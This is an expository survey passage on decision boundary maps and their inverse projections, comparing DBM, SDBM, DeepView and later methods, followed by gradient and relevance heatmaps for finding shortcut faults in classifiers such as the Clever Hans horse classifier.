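Decision Boundary Maps (DBM) lets the user choose any projection, then fits an inverse to it. The comparison used UMAP, a popular projection, and NNinv, a neural network that learns from the training data to predict an input's features from the coordinates of its dot. Neither step uses the class labels or the classifier.

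The choice of UMAP came from earlier tests. Rodrigues and colleagues made 112 maps, combining 28 projections with four classifiers trained to tell T-shirts from ankle boots. The classifiers were almost perfectly accurate and a flat boundary could separate the two classes, so a good map should show two compact zones with a smooth edge between them. Several projections failed to show this even on this easy task. Judging by eye, the researchers placed UMAP among the five best.

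Supervised Decision Boundary Maps (SDBM) trains one neural network to provide both P and P⁻¹. The first half, the encoder (P), reduces each input to two numbers, and the second half, the decoder (P⁻¹), rebuilds the input from them. Training penalises errors in rebuilding the input and in predicting its label, which tends to separate the classes in the layout. The labels are either the true classes or groups found by a clustering algorithm, so the layout doesn't depend on the classifier under study.

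DeepView also uses UMAP but changes the distances that UMAP works from. Two inputs count as close if their features are similar and the classifier treats them similarly. Changing the classifier therefore moves the dots, so DeepView cannot compare several classifiers on one layout the way Rodrigues, Hirata and Telea did. To map positions on the page back to inputs, DeepView runs UMAP with input and output swapped, then extends the result to the rest of the page by numerical optimisation.

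| | DBM | SDBM | DeepView |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Any, here UMAP | Encoder | UMAP with altered distances |
| Inverse projection | Separate neural network | Decoder | UMAP in reverse, then optimisation |
| Layout uses class labels | No | Yes | Through the classifier |
| Layout depends on the classifier | No | No | Yes |
| Computing time | Short | Shortest | Up to about 1,000 times longer |

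DeepView is slow partly because it compares every sample with every other, so doubling the number of samples quadruples the comparisons. On a desktop computer, SDBM's average training time stayed below ten seconds in every test. DeepView took more than 2.7 hours to prepare a map of a support vector machine from 5,000 samples with 500 features, and it could not produce maps larger than 150 by 150 pixels.

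### Measuring the quality of a map

People can't see a boundary in 784 dimensions, so they can't check a map against it by eye. Wang, Machado and Telea test whether an input keeps its class after being projected to two dimensions and back to the full space. Four of their measures do this, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Map accuracy | Share of data points x for which f(P⁻¹(P(x))) is the true class |
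| Data consistency | Share of data points x for which f(P⁻¹(P(x))) = f(x) |
| Map consistency | Share of map pixels p for which f(P⁻¹(P(P⁻¹(p)))) = f(P⁻¹(p)) |
| Class stability | Average number of round trips, up to ten, for which a pixel keeps its class, divided by ten |

If the classifier mistakes a 7 for a 1 and the 7's dot lies in the zone for 1, the dot lowers map accuracy but not data consistency, because the map correctly shows the classifier's mistake. Data consistency is therefore the better test of the map, since map accuracy also counts the classifier's errors. Both measures apply only where there are data points. Map consistency and class stability also cover the pixels between them, which are the reason for making a map.

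No method scored best on all four datasets. DBM scored best on handwritten digits, although it was the only method that used no labels. SDBM scored best on pictures of clothing. DeepView scored best on news reports with 5,000 features each, where DBM failed. On recordings from smartphone sensors, SDBM and DeepView scored about the same, and DBM scored slightly lower. SDBM drew the smoothest boundaries, but many of its pixels changed class after several round trips. DeepView's boundaries had visible breaks.

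Wang, Machado and Telea therefore recommend choosing a method by need. They suggest DBM for users who already have a preferred projection, and advise against DeepView for those with a large dataset and little time. Users can then compare the remaining options on the measures. But a high score shows that classes stay the same after the round trip only for the surface that the map covers, not for the rest of the space of possible inputs.

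### Planes through three real images

It is also possible to cut through the input space without flattening it. Any three points that are not on one line determine a plane, however many dimensions the space has. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, took three photographs from CIFAR-10 and ran a network on a grid of points in the plane through them. If the photographs are x₁, x₂ and x₃, each point has the form

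x₁ + a(x₂ − x₁) + b(x₃ − x₁)

When a and b are both zero, the result is the first photograph. When a = 1 and b = 0, it is the second, and when both are one third, it is an equal blend of all three. The method needs no learned projection or inverse, so the picture contains no projection errors. But it shows only one of an unlimited number of planes, and most of its points are blends that look like multiple exposures.

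The choice of plane strongly affects what the picture shows. When the researchers scrambled the pixels of the three photographs before drawing the planes, the resulting pictures were almost uniform. They also proved that a network whose output changes smoothly with its input must give nearly the same output for most images made of random pixels. One of their networks, a DenseNet, classified all such images as birds. Detailed zones appeared only near real photographs, so the researchers drew their planes there.

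They used the method to compare seven types of network, each trained three times from different random starting values. In a plane through images of an aeroplane, a frog and a bird, the convolutional networks, which are designed for images, all had similar zones. The vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer consistently had an "automobile" zone that the convolutional networks lacked. The plain fully connected network had the most fragmented zones.

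One plane might not be representative, so the researchers also measured how often two networks gave a point the same class, across 500 planes with 2,500 points each. With a standard training algorithm, separately trained copies of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, gave the same class to 84% of points. Agreement was 75% for the vision transformer and 67% for the MLP-Mixer. It tended to be higher for wider convolutional networks, which have more units in each layer.

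When some training labels are wrong, a network's test error first falls as the network becomes wider, then rises, then falls again. Somepalli and colleagues used the planes to help explain this pattern, training ResNet-18 at many widths with 20% of the labels wrong. Near the width where the error peaked, the zones broke into many small pieces that differed between training runs. Much narrower and much wider networks had fewer, more stable zones.

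The researchers concluded that the unstable fragments caused most of the extra error. The pictures suggested this explanation, and counts over 1,000 planes supported it. A network that fits wrongly labelled images must also assign the areas around them to the wrong class. These areas grew in the wider networks while the test error fell, so they were probably not the main cause.

All these pictures show a model after training. DeepVisualInsight, a tool that Yang, Lin and colleagues presented in 2022, makes a series of maps during training so that developers can follow how the zones form. It maps the network's internal representation of each input instead of the raw features. If it fitted each map separately, the same examples could land in different places every time, and a reader could not tell a change in the network from a change in the layout. The tool therefore trains its projection to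 keep successive maps similar where the network has changed little.

### The smallest change that flips a decision

People affected by a decision often want to know what would have changed it. A patient whom a model rates at high risk of heart disease might ask how much lower their blood pressure would have to be for a low rating. Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for an altered input that changes the model's answer. The counterfactual that changes the patient's data least is the nearest point across the decision boundary.

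On a decision map, the distance from a dot to the nearest edge of its zone does not match its distance to the class boundary in the full space. Wang, Machado and Telea therefore shade each pixel by an estimate of the true distance. To get the estimate, they take the artificial input for that pixel and run DeepFool, an algorithm that searches for a small change that alters the predicted class. Most pixels near an edge did have a boundary close by in the full space. In some DBM maps, however, so did pixels in the middle of a zone, where a reader would expect the prediction to be safe.

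*Decision Boundary Visualization for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Sohns, Garth and Leitte, 2023) instead uses flat slices, as Somepalli and colleagues do, but draws them around one person's data. The choice of slice depends partly on which features the person can change. For someone refused a loan, a slice along debt and savings would be more useful than one along age.

When a table has few enough possible inputs, a program can try them all. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, did this with language models. In one task, the model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers put all 1,920 combinations into words and recorded the model's answer to each, which gave them the complete boundary. They could then find the smallest change that would flip any prediction and compare it with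 the change the model proposed.

OpenAI's o3 always proposed a change that flipped the prediction, but went further than necessary. It overshot by an average of 16% of the full span of the data on the income task, and by 50% on a heart disease task with four features. When the researchers instead asked for the smallest possible change, only about 40% of o3's proposals flipped the prediction, and most stopped short of the boundary. None of the seven models found the smallest change in more than 32% of cases on any task.

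An unstable boundary could have explained these failures, so the researchers tested 50 rewordings of the income question on Llama 3.3 70B. Its predictions varied only in a narrow band along the boundary. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may describe themselves better, but plotting a boundary from a model's answers does not depend on whether the model can describe it.

### Language models that classify from examples

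A user can also turn a language model into a classifier by putting labelled examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. The examples take the place of training data, and the model's weights stay the same. If each example has only two features, the user can plot the class boundaries without projection, as with the iris classifier.

Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, wrote prompts that listed up to 256 pairs of numbers, each with one of two labels such as "Foo" and "Bar", and ended with an unlabelled pair for the model to label. They ran the model once for each point on a 50 by 50 grid, so each picture took 2,500 runs. Even when a straight line could separate the two classes, all six models in their main comparison, including GPT-4o, had ragged boundaries and scattered patches of the wrong class.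 Standard classifiers trained on the same examples had much smoother boundaries.

More examples raised accuracy but did not remove the patches. Shuffling the same 32 examples or renaming the labels changed the shape of the zones, although neither alters the task. The pictures made these irregularities obvious, while a test set of 100 points would probably miss many of them. Further training Llama 3 8B only on a two-class task with a straight boundary also made its boundaries smoother on tasks with curved boundaries and on tasks with three or four classes.

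Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) made similar plots with Claude Opus 4.6 in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*. For each of 20 tasks, with shapes such as spirals, rings and checkerboards, they gave Claude 60 labelled points and had it classify a 20-by-20 grid. They compared the results with those of 252 versions of standard classifiers. The closest match was a Gaussian process, a method that bases its predictions on nearby examples, which agreed with Claude on 91.6% of grid points. A classifier that copies the label of the single nearest example agreed on 91.0%. Most disagreements were near the boundaries.

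These results are compatible with the ragged boundaries reported in 2024, because copying the nearest label can itself produce a jagged boundary when the classes overlap. Garnelo and Czarnecki also repeated each plot ten times with the grid points in a different order and took the majority answer, which would remove some isolated patches. The two papers used different models and tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much smoother the boundaries of newer models have become.

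A two-feature plot also shows the model under the most favourable conditions. On ordinary datasets, Claude's accuracy fell as the number of columns grew. From about 16 columns, it did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common class, while the standard classifiers held steady or improved. The same happened when the researchers spread the information in two-feature tasks over as many as 64 columns. On the ordinary datasets, no standard classifier matched more than 64.8% of Claude's answers. The researchers did not let Claude run code, which it could have used to train a standard classifier.

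They also asked Claude to state the rule behind its answers and plotted the boundary that the rule implied. In four of the 20 tasks, the predictions largely fitted the data but the stated rule did not, and in another ten neither did. The stated rule was a poor substitute for a plot of Claude's answers, as were the counterfactuals that Mayne and colleagues studied.

### Boundaries between written replies

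Free text has far too many possible outputs to give each one a colour. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, calculate that a version of the language model Qwen3 has about 10 to the power of 169,790 possible replies. If each reply is a class, a prompt lies on a boundary when its two most probable replies are equally probable. They define a height for every prompt x:

height(x) = (log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₂ | x))²

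Here y₁ and y₂ are the two most probable replies. If their probabilities are 30% and 29%, the height is about 0.001, and if they are 60% and 3%, it is about 9. A height of zero marks a boundary. Since nobody can list all the replies, a program samples a few thousand and uses the two most probable in the sample. In tests on a small model, the estimates stabilized as the number of samples approached 20,000. For long replies, the sample may not include the most probable one.

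Liang and colleagues used this to compare models before and after alignment, the training that teaches a model, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. On a set of harmful prompts, the surface was much lower and flatter after alignment. They interpret the low areas as regions where the model strongly favours refusal.

But a low height only means that two replies are about equally probable. They could be two wordings of the same refusal, or a refusal and a harmful answer. Telling these cases apart requires reading the sampled replies.

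## Whether a boundary map shows the classifier or the drawing method

Jagged edges and small islands on a decision map can come from the classifier or from the projection and its inverse. The classifier determines only the colour of each pixel, while the projection and its inverse determine which artificial input the pixel stands for. A developer who sees these irregularities will probably conclude that the classifier is unstable there, even if the drawing method produced them. Blumberg, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MultiInv* that readers need a way to tell which of the two caused an irregularity.

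Map makers have known for years that some shapes on a boundary map can come from the drawing method. Rodrigues and colleagues treated jagged edges and small islands as clutter and proposed filtering them, which helps if they are artefacts but removes evidence if they are real. *Enhanced Decision Maps for Exploring Classification Models* (Wang, 2025) compared maps of the same classifiers made with DBM, SDBM and DeepView. SDBM's zones were typically long and radiated like the arms of a star, DeepView's were separate blobs, and DBM's were more varied. A classifier has only one set of decision zones, so these differences must come from the methods. DBM's maps also had islands that contained no data points, and Wang could not tell from the maps whether these islands existed in the full data space.

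### Maps beside the true zones

When the data has only three features, researchers can see a classifier's true decision zones and compare them with a map. Wang and Telea reduced the iris data to three features and two species, which left 100 flowers. They trained six classifiers: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest, a neural network, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They ran each one on a grid of 150 points per side, about 3.4 million points in all, to get its decision zones as solid regions. They then plotted the artificial inputs behind each map's pixels in the same three-dimensional space.

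For all three map methods, the inputs formed a surface that ran through the cloud of flower data points. DBM and SDBM produced smooth surfaces that missed many of the points, while DeepView produced a rougher one that stayed closer to them. The surfaces crossed the true boundary roughly at right angles. Each map showed only the line where the two met, and left out the parts of the true boundary above and below the surface.

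The maps did carry some information about the classifiers. Logistic regression, the support vector machine and the neural network had smoother true boundaries than the other three classifiers, and the maps showed this difference. The decision tree was a harder test because one of its zones consisted of two separate blocks, and only the DBM map showed two.

A follow-up by Wang and Telea, *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, repeated the comparison with six map methods. This time DBM used MDS, a projection designed to preserve distances, instead of UMAP. None of the six maps showed the decision tree's two blocks. A reader of the new DBM map would therefore have missed a real feature of the tree that the earlier DBM map showed.

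### Counting the dimensions of a map

Nobody can plot the surface for data with hundreds of features, so Wang and Telea measured its intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which points spread out locally. A sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two even when it is bent in three-dimensional space. To estimate this dimension, they took each point's 120 nearest neighbours, found the directions in which these vary most, and counted how many directions were needed to account for more than 95% of the variation. They then averaged the counts over all points.

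They first sent 5,000 data points from each of five datasets through the projection and back. If this lost no information, the dimension would stay the same.

| Dataset | Features | Original data | After DBM | After SDBM | After DeepView |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial clusters | 10 | 9.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Artificial clusters | 30 | 26.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Artificial clusters | 100 | 66.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
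| Smartphone sensors | 561 | 54.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 53.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

The same measurement on the pixels of the maps gave almost exactly 2 everywhere for DBM and SDBM. DeepView averaged 2.2, with values of up to 9 near data points. When the researchers sampled some of these areas on a much finer grid, the values also fell to about 2, so DeepView also produces a surface, though a more tightly folded one.

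The dimension estimates for the original data are rough. The clusters with 100 features have 100 dimensions, but the estimate was 66. For handwritten digits, the estimate fell from 53 to 20 when the follow-up used a different counting rule. The result for the maps does not depend on such details, since the estimates for DBM and SDBM are close to 2 under both rules.

The inverse projections in use are mostly smooth functions, which cannot make a flat image fill a space with more than two dimensions. The measurements are therefore more useful for showing how the surfaces differ than for establishing that they are surfaces. Wang and Telea defend the need to measure this by noting that mathematicians have known since 1890 of continuous curves that pass through every point of a square, so a two-dimensional map could in principle fill a space with more dimensions. Even such a map would be of little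 help in practice, since an image of 500 by 500 pixels samples only 250,000 inputs.

### A rule that the map misses

An invented classifier shows what can be lost. It has three features, x, y and z, and two rules:

- If z is greater than 1, the class is B.
- Otherwise, the class is A when x is below 0 and B when it is not.

Every training example has a z value between −0.1 and 0.1. The inverse projection learns from these examples, so the map's surface lies near z = 0. The map shows zones A and B separated by a straight boundary at x = 0. This shows the second rule correctly but doesn't show the first. For an input with x = −2, y = 0 and z = 1.5, the classifier returns B, but a reader who went by x and y would look for it deep inside zone A.

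Data consistency, map consistency and class stability would all still be perfect, because every data point and every pixel keeps its class on the round trip.

The missing rule matters only if the classifier receives inputs away from the surface. Suppose z measures the brightness of a medical scan. As long as a hospital keeps its old scanner, z stays near 0 and the map is a good guide. If the hospital buys a scanner that produces brighter scans, with a z of 1.5, the classifier assigns all of them to class B, which the map doesn't show. Only one direction leads off the surface when there are three features, but 782 do when the input is a handwritten digit with 784 pixels.

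### Smooth classifiers with jagged maps

A map can also show complexity that the classifier does not have. Suppose a sheet of paper passes through a flat wall, and a pencil line on the sheet marks where the two meet. If the sheet is smooth, the line is smooth. If the sheet is crumpled when the line is drawn, the line will be jagged once the sheet is flattened, even though the wall is flat.

Wang and Telea saw this in their follow-up with logistic regression, which has a flat boundary. DeepView and iLAMP, whose surfaces are crumpled, drew that boundary as a complicated line and even split the zones into pieces. The crumpling comes from staying close to the data points, which do not lie on any smooth sheet. DBM and SDBM have smooth surfaces but reproduce the data less accurately. Wang and Telea recommend the smoother methods, including one based on radial basis functions that passes exactly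 through the data points and is still fairly smooth. This seems right, because a smooth surface adds little jaggedness of its own and still shows real jaggedness wherever it crosses the boundary.

They also used gradient maps, which show how far the artificial input moves in the full space for each one-pixel step across the map. A jagged boundary is suspect where this distance is large. For DBM and SDBM, the distance tended to be largest along the decision boundaries, the parts readers most want to trust.

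Blumberg and colleagues designed MultiInv to be easier to predict. It works like satellite positioning, which finds a location from its distances to known points. For a blank position on the page, the program measures the distances to the dots of several training examples and assumes the same distances hold in the full space. With n features and n + 1 examples, these distances determine a single artificial input. The program repeats the calculation with different random sets of examples and keeps the most central result.

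The method depends on how well the projection preserves distances. One test dataset consisted of two rings interlocked like links in a chain. On a flat page the rings appear to cross, although they never touch, and the map was wrong near the false crossing. On bank marketing data with 63 features, the error in rebuilding inputs from an MDS layout was more than 100 times that of the other methods.

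Blumberg and colleagues also kept the layout fixed and changed the classifier. Some patterns remained whether they used a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest or logistic regression, and the researchers attribute these patterns to the inverse projection. Any map user can easily run this check, but it is not conclusive, because classifiers trained on the same data may learn the same boundary. A shared pattern would then be real.

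### Islands that join up elsewhere

Two separate patches of the same colour on a map may belong to a single decision zone that is connected somewhere off the mapped surface, just as two islands can be parts of one land mass that joins up below the water.

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) describes a way to check whether two islands of the same class are connected in the full input space. The method draws a straight line between one input from each island. If every point on the line has that class, the islands are connected. If not, the method moves the line's midpoint to a nearby input that does have the class, then repeats the procedure for each half. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) reports that experiments of this kind with networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, found that paths could join two samples of the same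 predicted class.

*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) tested the straight line between every pair of correctly classified ship images in a test set. Of these lines, 89% stayed inside the "ship" region. The remaining pairs were connected through other ship images, so all the images lay in one connected region. A map that showed these ships in several separate regions would be misleading.

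Some islands are real, however. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) describes a small network with two inputs in which one class has two separate zones, one where the inputs add up to more than 2 and another where they add up to less than −4. The decision tree trained on irises is another example. Finding a path between two islands proves that they belong to the same zone, but a failed search proves little because it may have missed a path. If the path runs through unrecognizable images, the connection has little practical meaning.

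### Arranging inputs by what the classifier uses

ShapDBM, which Watkin and colleagues presented in March 2026, tries to reduce fragmentation by basing the projection on the images' Shapley values. An ordinary projection compares pixels, so it places a white 2 on a blue wall far from a black 2 on a yellow wall.

Shapley values are scores for how much each feature contributed to the model's output. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a classifier's confidence in a class is 50% when it is given neither of two features, 70% when it is given only the first, 60% when it is given only the second and 90% when it is given both. The first feature adds 20 points on its own and 30 when the second is already present, so its Shapley value is the average, 25. The second feature's value is likewise 15. Together they account for the whole rise from 50%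 to 90%. With more features, the calculation averages over every order in which they could be added, so programs only approximate it.

Two images that the classifier recognises by similar features have similar Shapley values, so the projection places them close together. The inverse projection has to turn each position on the page into an ordinary image, because the classifier cannot take Shapley values as input.

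Watkin and colleagues tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-4 (photographs of aeroplanes, cats, deer and ships). They define map accuracy as the share of data points that lie in a zone of the class the classifier predicts for them.

| Dataset | Classifier accuracy | Map accuracy, pixel layout | Map accuracy, Shapley layout |
|---|---|---|---|
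| MNIST | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| SVHN | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-4 | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

The ordinary map of the house numbers showed a different class from the classifier's prediction at three out of four data points. The Shapley layout corrected most of these mismatches, but it made the map slightly worse on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-4, the ship zone covered much of the map, and only 16% of the images classified as aeroplanes lay in an aeroplane zone.

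Tidier zones are also weaker evidence than they look. The layout depends on how the classifier treats each image, so it tends to group images of the same predicted class whatever the zones are like in the full space. Watkin and colleagues argue that a simple network such as theirs should have compact zones with smooth boundaries, but that assumes part of what the map is meant to show. The artificial images had muted colours on SVHN and did not resemble the originals on CIFAR-4. The researchers see this as an advantage because the map then covers inputs further from the data, but it is a drawback for a developer who wants to know how the classifier will treat real photographs.

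The map did lead to a specific finding. The digits 3 and 7 each had several separate zones, and when the researchers looked at the images in them, they found that some zones held light digits on a dark background and others held dark digits on a light one. The digit 3 also had a zone for grey images. The researchers then filtered the images of 3s and 7s to remove brightness and keep only edges, and trained a network on the result. Accuracy rose by 1.3%, twice the 0.65% that an earlier team had gained by filtering all ten digits.

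The comparison is flawed because choosing which images to filter requires knowing which digit they show, and nobody knows that in advance when the network is in use. If the researchers also filtered the 3s and 7s in the test set, the network could have recognised any filtered image as a 3 or a 7, and the gain would be weak evidence about brightness.

Computing the Shapley values for SVHN took about 21 hours. A sample of 10,000 images took about three hours and gave a map accuracy of 86.2%, so sampling makes computing time less of an obstacle.

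### Moving the surface

*LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) lets the user move the surface instead. The method, Loss-Controlled Inverse Projection, trains a network to store the information that the projection loses about each input as 16 extra numbers. A second network rebuilds the input from those numbers and its two coordinates on the page. To keep the two kinds of information separate, a third network learns to predict the coordinates from the 16 numbers, and training penalises the first network when the prediction is accurate. For handwritten digits, the coordinates mostly determined which digit appeared, and the extra numbers determined its style, such as its slant.

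The program estimates the 16 numbers for each blank position on the page from those of the data points, which gives a fixed surface like that of any other method. The user can then choose a position and a target data point, and drag a slider. The program shifts the 16 numbers at that position towards those of the target, and the numbers at nearby positions by smaller amounts. The surface bulges towards the target, and the map's colours change to show the classifier's predictions along the new surface.

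Wang and colleagues demonstrated this on artificial data with three features and six classes, pulling the surface towards a target and then pushing it the other way. On larger datasets, they measured an intrinsic dimension of about 2 for the fixed surface and about 3 for the combined surfaces from 50 slider positions. The user can therefore see more of the space by moving the slider, but each image still shows a single surface.

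Neither repair would help with the invented classifier. Within the training data, z never affects the predicted class, so its Shapley value is zero and ShapDBM ignores it. In LCIP, every target is a data point, and every data point has a z near 0. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot go beyond the region enclosed by the data. If a few training examples had a z above 1, a user who thought to look there could choose one as the target and discover the first rule.

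There is also no evidence yet that people learn more about a classifier by moving the surface. The 15 participants in the LCIP study, students and researchers in visualisation, judged and edited pictures of animals and did not work with decision maps. They could edit a picture to make a dog smile, but at first struggled to understand what the sliders did.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers could measure how often each method misleads by mapping classifiers whose boundaries they already know. The iris experiment did this with three features. For 50 features, researchers could write the rules by hand, giving one classifier a flat boundary, another a class in two separate blocks, and a third a rule that applies only away from the data. People who had not seen the rules would then describe the boundaries from the maps. Any jagged edge they reported for the flat boundary would have to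 come from the drawing. The results might not carry over fully to trained networks, whose boundaries can be much more complicated.

A map of a trained network can be tested by its predictions about new inputs. Wang ran a simple version of this test by plotting test data on maps built from training data. On three of the four datasets, a larger share of test points than training points landed on the wrong colour. The problem was worst for DeepView, and it also appeared in data consistency, which does not count the classifier's own mistakes. A stricter test would use inputs from a different source, such as a new scanner, because test data usually resemble the training data and lie about as close to the surface.

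A similar test could check the brightness finding. Watkin and colleagues could repeat their training, this time applying the filter to two digits that the map showed as a single region each, and then test both networks on photographs that had not been filtered according to the correct answer. If the map showed a real weakness, filtering the 3s and 7s should help more than filtering the other two digits.

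## How pictures are used to find faults in a model

A decision map led Watkin and colleagues to suspect that their house-number classifier handled light and dark digits differently. The classifier's high accuracy could not have suggested this, because accuracy measures how often a model is wrong but not why. Supporters of visual debugging argue that a picture can suggest the reason and so help a developer decide what to change. Of the 542 visualisation techniques Chatzimparmpas surveyed, 129 support debugging or diagnosis.

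The case for using pictures to find faults is strongest when two models score equally well for different reasons. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers on photographs of horses. The classifiers' average precision, a measure of how consistently a model ranks horse photographs above others, was 80.5% and 81.6%. Heatmaps showed that one classifier relied mostly on the horse and its rider, while the other relied heavily on a photographer's mark in the corner of some pictures. The second classifier would probably do badly on photographs from elsewhere, a weakness that the scores did not reveal.

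### What developers look for

The table lists four common kinds of fault, with invented examples for a classifier of skin photographs.

| Fault | Example | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Someone labelled a photograph of a melanoma as a harmless mole | Correct the label |
| Shortcut | Most melanoma photographs include a ruler, and the classifier relies on the ruler | Remove the rulers, or add them to the other classes |
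| Weak subgroup | The classifier makes many mistakes on dark skin, which is rare in the training data | Collect more examples |
| Coding error | The program swaps red and blue when it loads an image | Correct the program |

These faults need very different repairs, so a developer who guesses wrong may spend months collecting photographs when the program needed one corrected line. Shortcuts are particularly hard to detect from accuracy because test data usually come from the same source as the training data. The test images contain the same rulers, so the classifier does well on them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that explanation methods have repeatedly uncovered hidden faults in accurate models, and that shortcuts are common in medical models.

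### Heatmaps from gradients

To draw a heatmap, a program computes a number for every pixel, called a feature attribution. The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one pixel becomes slightly brighter and the others stay the same. If brightening a pixel by one unit raises the score for "horse" by 0.02, the pixel's gradient is 0.02. Deep learning software computes the gradients of all pixels in a single backward pass through the network, so these heatmaps take very little computation.

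A gradient shows what would change the score from its present value, which can differ from what produced that value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one feature:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a heatmap of the gradient would leave x blank even though x alone determines the output.

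Their own method, integrated gradients, collects gradients along a path. The developer first chooses a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of any information, such as a black image. The program moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the real input x, averages each feature's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in that feature:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

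F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the one-feature network with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the change in x, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole rise in the output.

With two features, the method has to divide the credit. Suppose the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the path x₁ equals α and x₂ equals 3α, so x₁ is always the smaller one. The gradient is therefore 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ all the way, which gives

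- x₁: (1 − 0) × 1 = 1
- x₂: (3 − 0) × 0 = 0

The attributions add up to 1, the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. In general, attributions from integrated gradients add up to the difference between these two outputs. Programs approximate the integral with a limited number of points, usually 20 to 300, and developers can compare the sum with the difference to see whether they need more points.

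Shapley values, which ShapDBM uses to arrange images, would give each feature 0.5 in this example, because raising either feature alone leaves the output at 0 and raising both brings it to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". Two reasonable methods can therefore produce different heatmaps of the same prediction.

The baseline also affects the picture. With a black baseline, every black pixel in the photograph has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so its attribution is zero however much the model relies on it. A developer who suspects that a model relies on a black mark needs a different baseline.

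Sundararajan and colleagues used attributions to find faults in two models. One model sorted questions by the kind of answer they required, and the attributions showed that it treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. The other predicted whether a molecule would act on a particular biological target. In its heatmaps, several atoms had identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers examined the network's design and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. As a result, any two atoms of the same type with the same numbers and types of bonds contributed equally. This is good evidence for visual debugging, because the researchers noticed the pattern in a heatmap and could then find its cause by inspecting the network itself.

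### Heatmaps from relevance

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the model's output score and divides it among the units of the layer before, then divides each unit's share among the units of the layer before that, until it reaches the pixels. The basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the later layer, and zᵢⱼ is the amount that unit i in the earlier layer contributed to unit j. If unit i supplied a third of unit j's input, it receives a third of unit j's relevance.

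Suppose a network gives an image a score of 10 for "horse". Two units, A and B, contributed 6 and 4 to the score, so these are their relevances. Two thirds of A's input came from pixel 1 and one third from pixel 2. One quarter of B's input came from pixel 1 and three quarters from pixel 2.

| Unit | Relevance | Passed to pixel 1 | Passed to pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
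| Total | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The total is 10 at every layer, a property known as conservation. Some contributions can be negative, so a pixel may end up with negative relevance, which counts as evidence against the class.

Lapuschkin and colleagues prefer LRP to the plain gradient because LRP explains the score itself. They compared the two on a network that played Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The network learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball would bounce behind it. As training progressed, LRP heatmaps showed more relevance on the tunnel area, whereas gradient heatmaps never highlighted it.

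Sundararajan and colleagues raised the main theoretical objection to LRP by constructing two networks that return the same output for every input but have different LRP heatmaps. A heatmap can therefore depend on details of the network that don't affect its predictions. LRP also has many variants of its basic rule, and Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, stress that good results depend on matching the rule to each part of the network.

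### The horse classifier

The classifier that relied on the photographer's mark was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small patches of an image as statistics and computes a weighted sum of them. Its training photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection that researchers used to compare models, with 9,963 images and 20 classes of object.

On many horse photographs, LRP placed most of the relevance on a copyright notice in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a notice, and researchers had overlooked them for almost a decade. Lapuschkin and colleagues named this kind of fault after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

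They tested the suspicion by editing images. When they removed the mark from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's answer barely changed. When they added the mark to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse. Because each pair of images differed only in the mark, the edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmap. The edits cover only a few pictures, but the average heatmap for all horse photographs also showed relevance concentrated at the bottom and in the lower left corner.

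The same classifier recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture. In some photographs the boat itself had negative relevance because it hid part of the water.

Looking through thousands of heatmaps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to sort them:

1. A program computes an LRP heatmap for every photograph in a class.
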